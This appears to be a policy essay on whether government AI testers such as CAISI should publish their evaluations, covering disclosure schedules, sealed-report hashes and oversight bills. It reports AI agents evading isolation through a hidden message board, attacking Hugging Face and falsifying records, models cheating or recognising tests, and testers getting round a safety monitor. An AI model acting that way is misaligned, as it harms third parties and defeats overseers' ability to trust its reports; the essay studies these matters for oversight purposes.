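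Outsiders can also check published government scores against other people's audits. CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in its May and July 2026 reports, after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. Neither report mentioned the audit. In July, CAISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 89.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 87.1%, but a model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score only about 84%. The two models may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original fixes from their training. CAISI may also have given partial credit, since it describes the score as the share of checks that a model's code passed. Because CAISI published the scores, outsiders can see the discrepancy, though they can't tell which explanation is right.

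### What critics made of CAISI's DeepSeek reports

Because CAISI published its reports on DeepSeek, outsiders could criticize them. The harshest criticism came from Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the September 2025 report "a political hit piece". Hartford makes AI models that lack the usual refusals and has a stake in defending open models. Some of his complaints were political, but others concerned method, and readers could check several of them.

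Nobody outside CAISI could reproduce the results of its private tests. The need to keep questions secret doesn't explain why outsiders know so little about how the tests work. In May 2026, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, its private software test, but its July report still gave only a few sentences about it.

Hartford was only partly right that CAISI had left out other open models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists four American models in the comparison, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Meta's Llama was not among them, so it was still fair to ask whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards were typical of open models.

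His claim that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison appears wrong. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI explained in its report why it had compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the limits of doing so.

Hartford also accused CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which doesn't. CAISI was clearer on this kind of point in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. It said it had run the model on its own servers, that the developer's service might give different results, and that anyone hosting the model could get around its safeguards. It is unknown whether CAISI had its critics in mind.

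The accusation of political bias had some basis in how the government presented the report. NIST announced it with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". This is a good reason to read the summary sceptically, but it doesn't show that any score was wrong. Hartford himself accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than heavily protected American ones, which he attributed to lower spending on safety training.

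The 2026 report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro also drew suspicion. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index showed a steady one. CAISI wrote only that American models tend to lead by about eight months. The two findings may also be compatible, since the same eight months will produce a larger difference in scores if models everywhere start improving faster.

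A better criticism is that CAISI made its disagreement with DeepSeek look bigger than it was by leaving out DeepSeek's more modest estimate of V4 Pro. CAISI wrote that, judging by DeepSeek's data, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. But DeepSeek's technical paper put it three to six months behind the leaders, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, which adds that the gap felt larger.

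The closest CAISI has come to a reply is its statement that it chose its tests in advance, but it could still have chosen kinds of test on which it expected Chinese models to do badly. More reassuringly, CAISI's conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of UK AISI, which found that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. The two institutes work together, so this is not a fully independent check.

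Nobody could examine the government's case for its June export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before Anthropic took both offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic publicly disputed how serious the jailbreak behind the restrictions was, while White House adviser David Sacks said the company had declined to fix it.

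A published evaluation could have helped customers decide whom to believe. The case for keeping the jailbreak secret was much weaker once the problem was addressed and the restrictions were lifted, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes.

### What legislators can't tell

Legislators who fund a testing body need to know whether it does careful work, whether it reports what it finds, and whether anyone acts on its warnings. They can learn little of this from a statement that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations.

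Senator Ted Budd's letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish shows how much a legislator may have to rely on public documents. The letter cites a newspaper for the news that CAISI had stopped publishing, and its two examples of CAISI's work are the published DeepSeek reports. Budd may also have had private briefings, but he couldn't have used a secret evaluation of an American model to make his case in public.

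A score alone shows little about how thorough the testers were. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that if an agent books a flight, testers who check only the final booking may miss a serious mistake along the way. A legislator who hears that an agent passed 90% of its tests can't tell whether the testers read the full records or checked only the outcomes.

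Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in February 2025 that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready. UK AISI had just taken its present name and announced a partnership with a defence laboratory. UK AISI has published so many of its hacking tests that people can judge whether her warning came true for them, which they can't do for CAISI's unpublished tests.

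Secrecy also makes it hard to decide how much money CAISI needs. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. It says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press gives a higher ratio for funding.

Without CAISI's reports, Congress can't tell whether CAISI found nothing because it is too small, or found many flaws that officials classified or companies chose not to mention. A bigger budget would help if CAISI is too small, but it wouldn't get withheld findings published. CAISI has found flaws before, including ways around Anthropic's safeguards that the company later described.

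Legislators also can't rule out that officials have softened a finding. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that critics of CAISI's new reporting line to the White House fear its findings "could be altered or muted", but the article gives no example of an altered finding.

If officials softened a report, a published series would offer some clues. Because CAISI published its report on V4 Pro, readers noticed that it didn't cover weapons or safeguards. Honest officials also have no way to show that they didn't soften a report if it is unpublished.

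Finding out whether anyone acted on a warning is equally hard. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. In September 2026 the president asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if companies also set up their own evaluations or hired outside firms.

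The government itself may sometimes ignore a test. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president. If so, secrecy meant officials did not have to explain why they set aside their own experts' work, or say whether those experts agreed with them.

Congress can oversee secret work without making it public. Its committees already review intelligence programmes in closed sessions and could read CAISI's reports in the same way. Classification is therefore probably a much smaller problem than the lack of any duty to tell Congress about the tests. It still limits oversight, because few legislators could spot a badly designed scoring rule on their own, and in a closed session they can't consult most of the outside experts who might.

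### Companies that know and companies that don't

A company that doesn't know which models the government is likely to restrict has to guess which ones it can safely build products on. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, gives the most detailed account of the harm this causes. Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes AI software for litigators, and he wrote the declaration for Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House framework.

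Legion lost access to Fable 5 without notice on June 12, 2026, while Rothrock was in the middle of four large projects, and did not get it back for 18 days. According to Rothrock, changing models partway through a project sets the company back weeks, because it tunes its software to each model's behaviour. He has since had to consider moving some of his few engineers to building backups, which would be worthwhile only if another sudden suspension is likely. His developers live in Canada, and the June order barred all foreign nationals, so he also doesn't know whether a future restriction would stop them from using a model. He says he can't answer customers who ask whether the product could go offline overnight.

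Rothrock argues that unpublished criteria create a "two-tier market", in which companies inside the review process know the rules and those outside do not. He has a stake in the dispute because Legion had sued the government over the suspension, though it dropped the case once the models returned. Much of the harm he describes came from the suspension rather than from the unpublished criteria. Publishing the criteria would not have kept Fable 5 online, but might have helped him estimate the risk of relying on it.

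He also can't tell whether his competitors were treated better. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline for ordinary customers, Lutnick told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American organizations. SecureWorld describes them as federal agencies, cyber defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure. ONCD has since refused to release its messages about which partners it cleared for early access to other models. Rothrock concedes that the records might show that officials applied fair criteria evenly.

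A model that finds holes in software helps both attackers and defenders, so there is a strong case for letting some organizations, such as power companies, use it first to repair their systems. The value of that head start depends on excluding almost everyone else. This justifies unequal access for a limited time, but it doesn't justify withholding the selection criteria from companies that might qualify. A small firm that protects hospitals could be a good candidate and never learn how to apply.

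Smaller governments have a similar problem. A country without its own testing body depends on what the American and British institutes publish, unless one of them shares results privately. In 2026, UK AISI published an analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. The institute urged defenders to act before those abilities became available without the closed models' safeguards. Because the analysis was public, a hospital in a country with no access agreement could read the warning as soon as a British bank could, whereas private briefings would have reached only the institute's partners.

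Test results can be misleading when some developers know more about the test than others. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Its competitors don't have this access. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the questions, and the 50 it can't see provide a way to check. If the two sets are equally hard, much better scores on the other 250 would be suspicious. A government that showed its tests to one developer but not another would create the same doubt, and might not disclose that it had done so.

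### Whether secrecy reduces trust

People would presumably trust a tester less if it hid its results, but this is hard to show. An ordinary opinion poll can't isolate the effect of secrecy, since people may also lack confidence in government testing because they dislike the administration, fear AI or think officials don't understand the technology. A poll taken in late 2026 would also reflect the growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents that the Associated Press described.

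Researchers would need an experiment to isolate the effect of secrecy on trust. They could describe the same government test to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that the results were public and the other that officials had withheld them, and compare how much each group trusted the tester. The wording would matter because "the government tested this model" might make one person think of scientists and another think of spies. Researchers would also have to ask about the testing itself, since a person can trust CAISI's staff and still distrust the officials who decide what it publishes.

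Two critics offer some weaker evidence of how secrecy could reduce trust. Hartford cited CAISI's private benchmarks as a reason to reject its conclusions, and Rothrock wrote that he couldn't distinguish a neutral security decision from an arbitrary one. Each man described a specific thing he couldn't check. But both had a stake in the matter, and their opinions don't show how common such views are.

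Publishing evidence of a tester's mistakes may lower confidence in the tester, at least for a while, but this is useful if the confidence was misplaced. For example, many people relied on SWE-bench Verified more than it deserved, and OpenAI's audit gave them a good reason to stop.

### What publication costs

The best-documented harm from publishing tests is that models learn the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about problems in SWE-bench Verified, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside information. OpenAI now calls for more privately written tests. A government can avoid most of this harm by publishing scores without the questions.

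Testers may also be less candid in reports that will be published. Suppose one of Heron's testers suspects, but can't prove, that the model recognized the test and behaved better than usual. The tester would probably mention this in a private memo but might leave it out of a public report that the developer's lawyers will read, and officials would lose an early warning. This concern is plausible, and American law protects officials' internal advice partly for the same reason. But the concern applies mainly to drafts and tentative judgements, and is a weaker reason to withhold a score that the testers have already checked.

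A developer may also respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the testers access to its next model, though there is no public evidence that this has happened to a government tester. If UK AISI published one more report on a released model and then lost the chance to test the next one before release, the public would probably be worse off. The EU's AI Office faces less of this risk because it can demand access.

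Published findings can also mislead people who don't read them closely. According to Hartford, the 2025 DeepSeek report prompted online claims that China was spying through the downloaded models, though the report contained no evidence of this. Withholding the report might not have prevented such rumours. When the government restricted Fable 5 without publishing an evaluation, people had even less information.

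Publishing also takes staff time, which matters for a body as small as CAISI. For its 21-page report on GLM-5.2, staff had to describe the tests, explain the statistics and state which safeguards were on. But officials who rely on the results need most of that information too.

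## Ways to disclose more without releasing dangerous details

A government can report each test in two documents, a public summary and an annex for the few people who need the dangerous details. Officials can then set dates for releasing what is in the annex, prove that nobody has rewritten it, and let outsiders check it. Car-safety regulators, software security teams and private AI testers already use versions of most of these methods, and their experience shows where each one fails.

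### A public summary with a restricted annex

The testers write the summary and the annex as soon as they finish testing. In Heron's case, the summary would cover all six details in general terms, and the annex would hold the layout of the simulated network and the records of the successful attacks. Officials with security clearances would get the whole annex immediately, and the developer would get the parts it needs for repairs. The public would get the summary on the day the model went on sale. Customers could then check which version the government had tested and whether the tests covered the risks they care about.

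People can learn a lot from a short summary of test results when the testing method is public, as it is for American crash-test ratings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys new cars from dealers and crashes them into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour. It also tests side impacts and the risk of rolling over. It publishes its procedures and gives each car up to five stars. Federal rules require the manufacturer to print the stars on the new car's window sticker, or a statement that the government has not rated the car. Buyers can therefore tell whether a car did badly or was never tested, but people can't tell this about an AI model from CAISI's website.

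A drawback of publishing the procedure is that carmakers design for the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private tester, took seven small SUVs that had its top rating for one kind of driver's-side crash and repeated the crash on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating again. AI testers can limit this problem by publishing their tools but not their tasks, as UK AISI did when it released Inspect, the software framework it built for its evaluations.

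The method fails if officials move everything awkward into the annex and reduce the summary to "no serious risk found". They have less room to do this if they decide which kinds of detail to withhold before they see the results. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes such a policy at a private tester. METR assigns information to six levels, from public to known only within one project. The most restricted level includes an unreleased model's abilities, the dates of its tests and the name of its developer. More of METR's staff can see its own methods and tasks, and it eventually publishes much of that work.

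### Release after a fix or a launch

Software security researchers have long delayed publishing dangerous findings. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who has a limited time to fix it before the finding is published. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports in the United States, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

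The deadline runs from the date of the report, so a maker can't keep a flaw secret by failing to repair it. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. It leaves out the technical details, so customers learn that a problem exists without learning how to exploit it.

A tester could set the same kind of deadline for a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and then also tell the public whether the developer had fixed it. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices could apply to AI. With AI, the technique may have to stay secret even after the deadline, because variants of a jailbreak can still work after a repair.

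A delayed report can also come too late to be useful. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December UK AISI was reporting on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A report on GPT-6 Astra published 90 days after its launch would have reached many customers as they were about to switch to the newer model. This is a reason to publish scores at launch and delay only the details that could help an attacker.

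### A fingerprint of the sealed report

Officials could change a report while it is secret, and readers of the eventual release would have no way to know. A cryptographic commitment lets readers detect such changes. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. With SHA-256, a standard published by NIST, the hash is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Changing one comma in the report produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the report from its hash.

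The agency would make the commitment in four steps:

1. The testers finish the report, R, and generate a long random number, r.
2. They join the two and compute c = SHA-256(r ‖ R), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. The agency publishes c with a date and a report number, and keeps R and r secret.
4. When it releases the report, it also releases r. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is c.

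The random number prevents anyone from guessing the result and checking the guess against the hash. Heron made 20 attempts, so it could have succeeded anywhere from 0 to 20 times. Without the random number, if the rest of the report followed a standard form, a competitor could write all 21 versions, hash each one and see which matched. With a secret 256-bit number in front of the text, the competitor would have to guess that number too.

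To cheat, the agency would need to prepare two different reports with the same hash. The fastest known general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take a computer making a billion billion attempts per second roughly ten trillion years.

A single hash works only if the agency eventually releases the whole report. To release the six details on different dates, the agency can hash each one separately, with its own random number, and then hash the six results together:

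C = SHA-256(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ c₃ ‖ c₄ ‖ c₅ ‖ c₆)

It publishes only C at first. To release the scope at launch, it publishes the scope part of the report, that part's random number and the hashes of the other five parts. Readers can then confirm that the scope matches C without seeing the other parts.

A matching hash proves that the text is the one the agency sealed, but not that the test was sound. If a faulty scorer counted crashes as successful attacks, the hash of the incorrect report would still match. The hash also would not show that a senior official had softened the report before the agency sealed it, so the testers should seal their version before anyone outside the team reviews it.

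The agency could also seal two reports on the same test, one alarming and one reassuring, and later release whichever suited it. A public register with one numbered entry per test would make this harder, provided an auditor checked the entries against the tests. The agency could also never release a report, but the public would at least know that the report existed and was overdue.

### Review by people with clearances

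Someone has to read the sealed annex to judge whether the test was any good. In the United States, cleared members of congressional committees, inspectors general (who investigate agencies from within), and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do this. They would get the full report soon after the testers finished it, compare it with the public summary, and ask what officials did about the findings. They could then tell the public whether the summary was accurate.

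The GAO can start a review without being mentioned in the June executive order. It has a general legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them, except over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. That exception might matter for the NSA's tests but should matter much less for CAISI's. An inspector general who finds a serious problem can report it to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days.

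AI testers could copy a rule that applies to Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister can require the committee to leave out material that would harm the intelligence agencies' work, but each report to Parliament must state whether anything has been left out.

This kind of review depends on the reviewers' independence as well as their technical skill. A president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A reviewer who finds that a summary is false may also be unable to explain publicly what is false about it. The most useful power for reviewers would be to state publicly, without the agency's approval, that a summary does not fairly describe the results.

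### What outsiders published about the Hugging Face attack

Independent investigators can sometimes publish a surprising amount about a sensitive event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

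The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also published a timeline, extracts from the agents' reasoning and an account of how some agents had falsified small parts of their records.

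The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI intended them for release;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, in order;
- how they reasoned about it;
- whether they tried to conceal it;
- how they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. They had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

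OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. A private version contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

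That statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter. METR also reported how complete its evidence was. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which they told OpenAI was not enough. OpenAI invited them back and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 records. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their records. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

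The arrangement still did not guarantee METR the right to publish. METR acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, because the records were too long for three people to read. Much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that Sol had made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

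OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Publishing separately let readers compare the two accounts instead of getting one version that both sides had negotiated.

METR's terms have improved. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group wrote that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, partly because it was all done under non-disclosure agreements. For its later report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

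A stronger contract would set a publication date, limit redactions to listed reasons and send disputes to a third party. It would also let the evaluator state that it disagreed with a redaction. The developer could still refuse to sign, or define the questions so narrowly that the answers would do it no harm. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legal safe harbour for good-faith researchers, because companies' terms of service often block safety research and companies sometimes suspend the accounts of people who do it. This would protect outsiders who test public models without an invitation, but it would not give them access to unreleased ones.

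### Tests in which neither side sees everything

A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and a government doesn't want to hand over its questions. Privacy-preserving testing aims to produce a score without either side seeing the other's secrets. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March that CAISI would study such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for secure computing. (A CRADA is a collaborative research and development agreement.)

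The partners will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, as ExecutiveGov explains. The data's owner keeps it on its own computers and gives the researcher imitation data in the same format, which the researcher uses to write the analysis code. The owner then checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. In an AI test, both sides have something to protect, so both would have to approve the code and the computer it runs on. The government might then receive Heron's score without the developer seeing the layout of the simulated network.

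Such a barrier would be more reliable than developers' promises to UK AISI not to log its questions, and it could let outside researchers run tests that developers currently reserve for governments.

But a score alone leaves out too much. CAISI searched and read the records of its tests to find that models had cheated, which it could not do if it received only a percentage. The developer could also load a different model from the one it sells, unless it first committed to a hash of the model's files. Someone allowed to run many analyses on the same private data can sometimes work out what the data contain.

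The agreement with OpenMined is for research into these methods. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and mentions measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity as one use. Its announcement doesn't mention unreleased models or commit CAISI to publishing any test results, so the scores from private tests could also stay private.

### A disclosure schedule for Heron

Suppose Heron's testers finish on March 17 and seal their report on March 20. That day, the agency publishes the report's hash under a number instead of the model's name. The developer and cleared reviewers receive their parts of the annex. On April 7, the developer puts Heron on sale and the agency publishes its summary.

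| Detail | Public on April 7 | Restricted from March 20 | Later public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attack on an office network by a model working alone; industrial machinery, fraudulent emails and refusals not tested | Layout of the network: cleared reviewers only | When the agency retires the test |
| Checkpoint | Tested the March 3 version; the developer released the March 24 version | Both names, until launch: developer and cleared reviewers | Nothing left to release |
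| Access and safeguards | Helpful-only version, no filters, ten working days, no further training | How the developer's filters work: developer and cleared reviewers | None while it remains a trade secret |
| Method | Command line and scanning tools, no internet, 10 million tokens per attempt, two days of elicitation, scoring rule | Tasks and instructions: cleared reviewers only | When the agency retires the test, except for attacks that still work |
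| Result and uncertainty | 6 of 20 attempts (15–52%); previous model 2 of 20 (3–30%) | Records of the six attacks: cleared reviewers, and the developer with the network's layout removed | When the attacks no longer work |
| What was done about it | Developer added a monitor and later altered it; nobody has tested the altered version | How testers got round the first monitor: developer and cleared reviewers | By June 18: that testers got round it once in two days |

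June 18 is 90 days after the developer received the report. The agency could publish the last item earlier if its tests showed that the altered monitor worked. If the monitor still failed on June 18, the agency would say so and keep the technique secret.

On April 7, a hospital choosing an AI model could learn from the summary that the government had not tested the finished product. The summary would not explain how to attack a network.

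For models that never go on sale, the agency could give the names only to the cleared reviewers and publish an annual total of tests, which Congress could check against the numbered hashes. The schedule also needs a rule for exceptions, which could require an official who wants to postpone a date to give the reviewers a written reason and set a new date. Otherwise, any item could stay in the third column forever.

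### Laws and pledges on disclosure

No American statute requires CAISI to publish its evaluations. Congress has never formally authorized the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Most current proposals would give the government more information or make companies publish more about themselves.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Government's own findings | Information from companies |
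|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 | Test results go to Congress | Code, training data and model files go to the Energy Department |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Introduced in February 2026 | No duty to publish reported | No audits reported |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Under revision in November 2026 | No duty to publish reported | Companies publish risk reports; audits go to CAISI |
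| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced in August 2026 | No duty to publish reported | Internal figures go to CAISI, if the company takes part |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Principles without bill text, October 2026 | No duty to publish reported | Companies disclose risks and what they do about them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Not covered | Companies publish redacted audits |

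S. 2938, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to making government findings public. It would set up a federal testing programme in the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part. Within 360 days, and yearly after that, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan that includes test results, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Congress could publish the results, but they wouldn't automatically be public. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

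Several bills would strengthen CAISI without requiring it to disclose more about its tests. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes S. 3952, which would put CAISI into law and require science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets for AI research, but not safety test results. It would also order a GAO review of regulations that hinder AI, but not of CAISI's testing. The bill on self-improving AI would require CAISI's pre-deployment tests to measure whether a model can do AI research by itself. Its sponsors would let testers ask how much of a developer's work proceeds without human review, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that participation would remain voluntary.

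On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework that calls for continuous testing by the government and outside groups. An aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national-security expertise, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Dividing the tests this way could allow more disclosure, because outside testers would have fewer classified methods to protect.

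Illinois has gone further than any other state on company audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

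The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether the developer removed too much. The Illinois General Assembly exempted from the state's freedom-of-information law any unredacted copy that officials do hold.

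The Illinois audits also differ from government tests because they check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass. The law requires developers to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could discourage a company from misdescribing a government's findings. But it does not require CAISI or any other government tester to publish its own account.

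Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Such evaluators could see problems that a tester with ten days' access would miss. What the public learns from them will depend on their contracts, and the pledges don't cover tests by CAISI or UK AISI.

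The new Congress will return to the subject in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the version she and Obernolte introduced would have put CAISI into law and had it license the companies' auditors. A requirement that CAISI publish its own results would fit in the same bill, but the reported changes don't include one.
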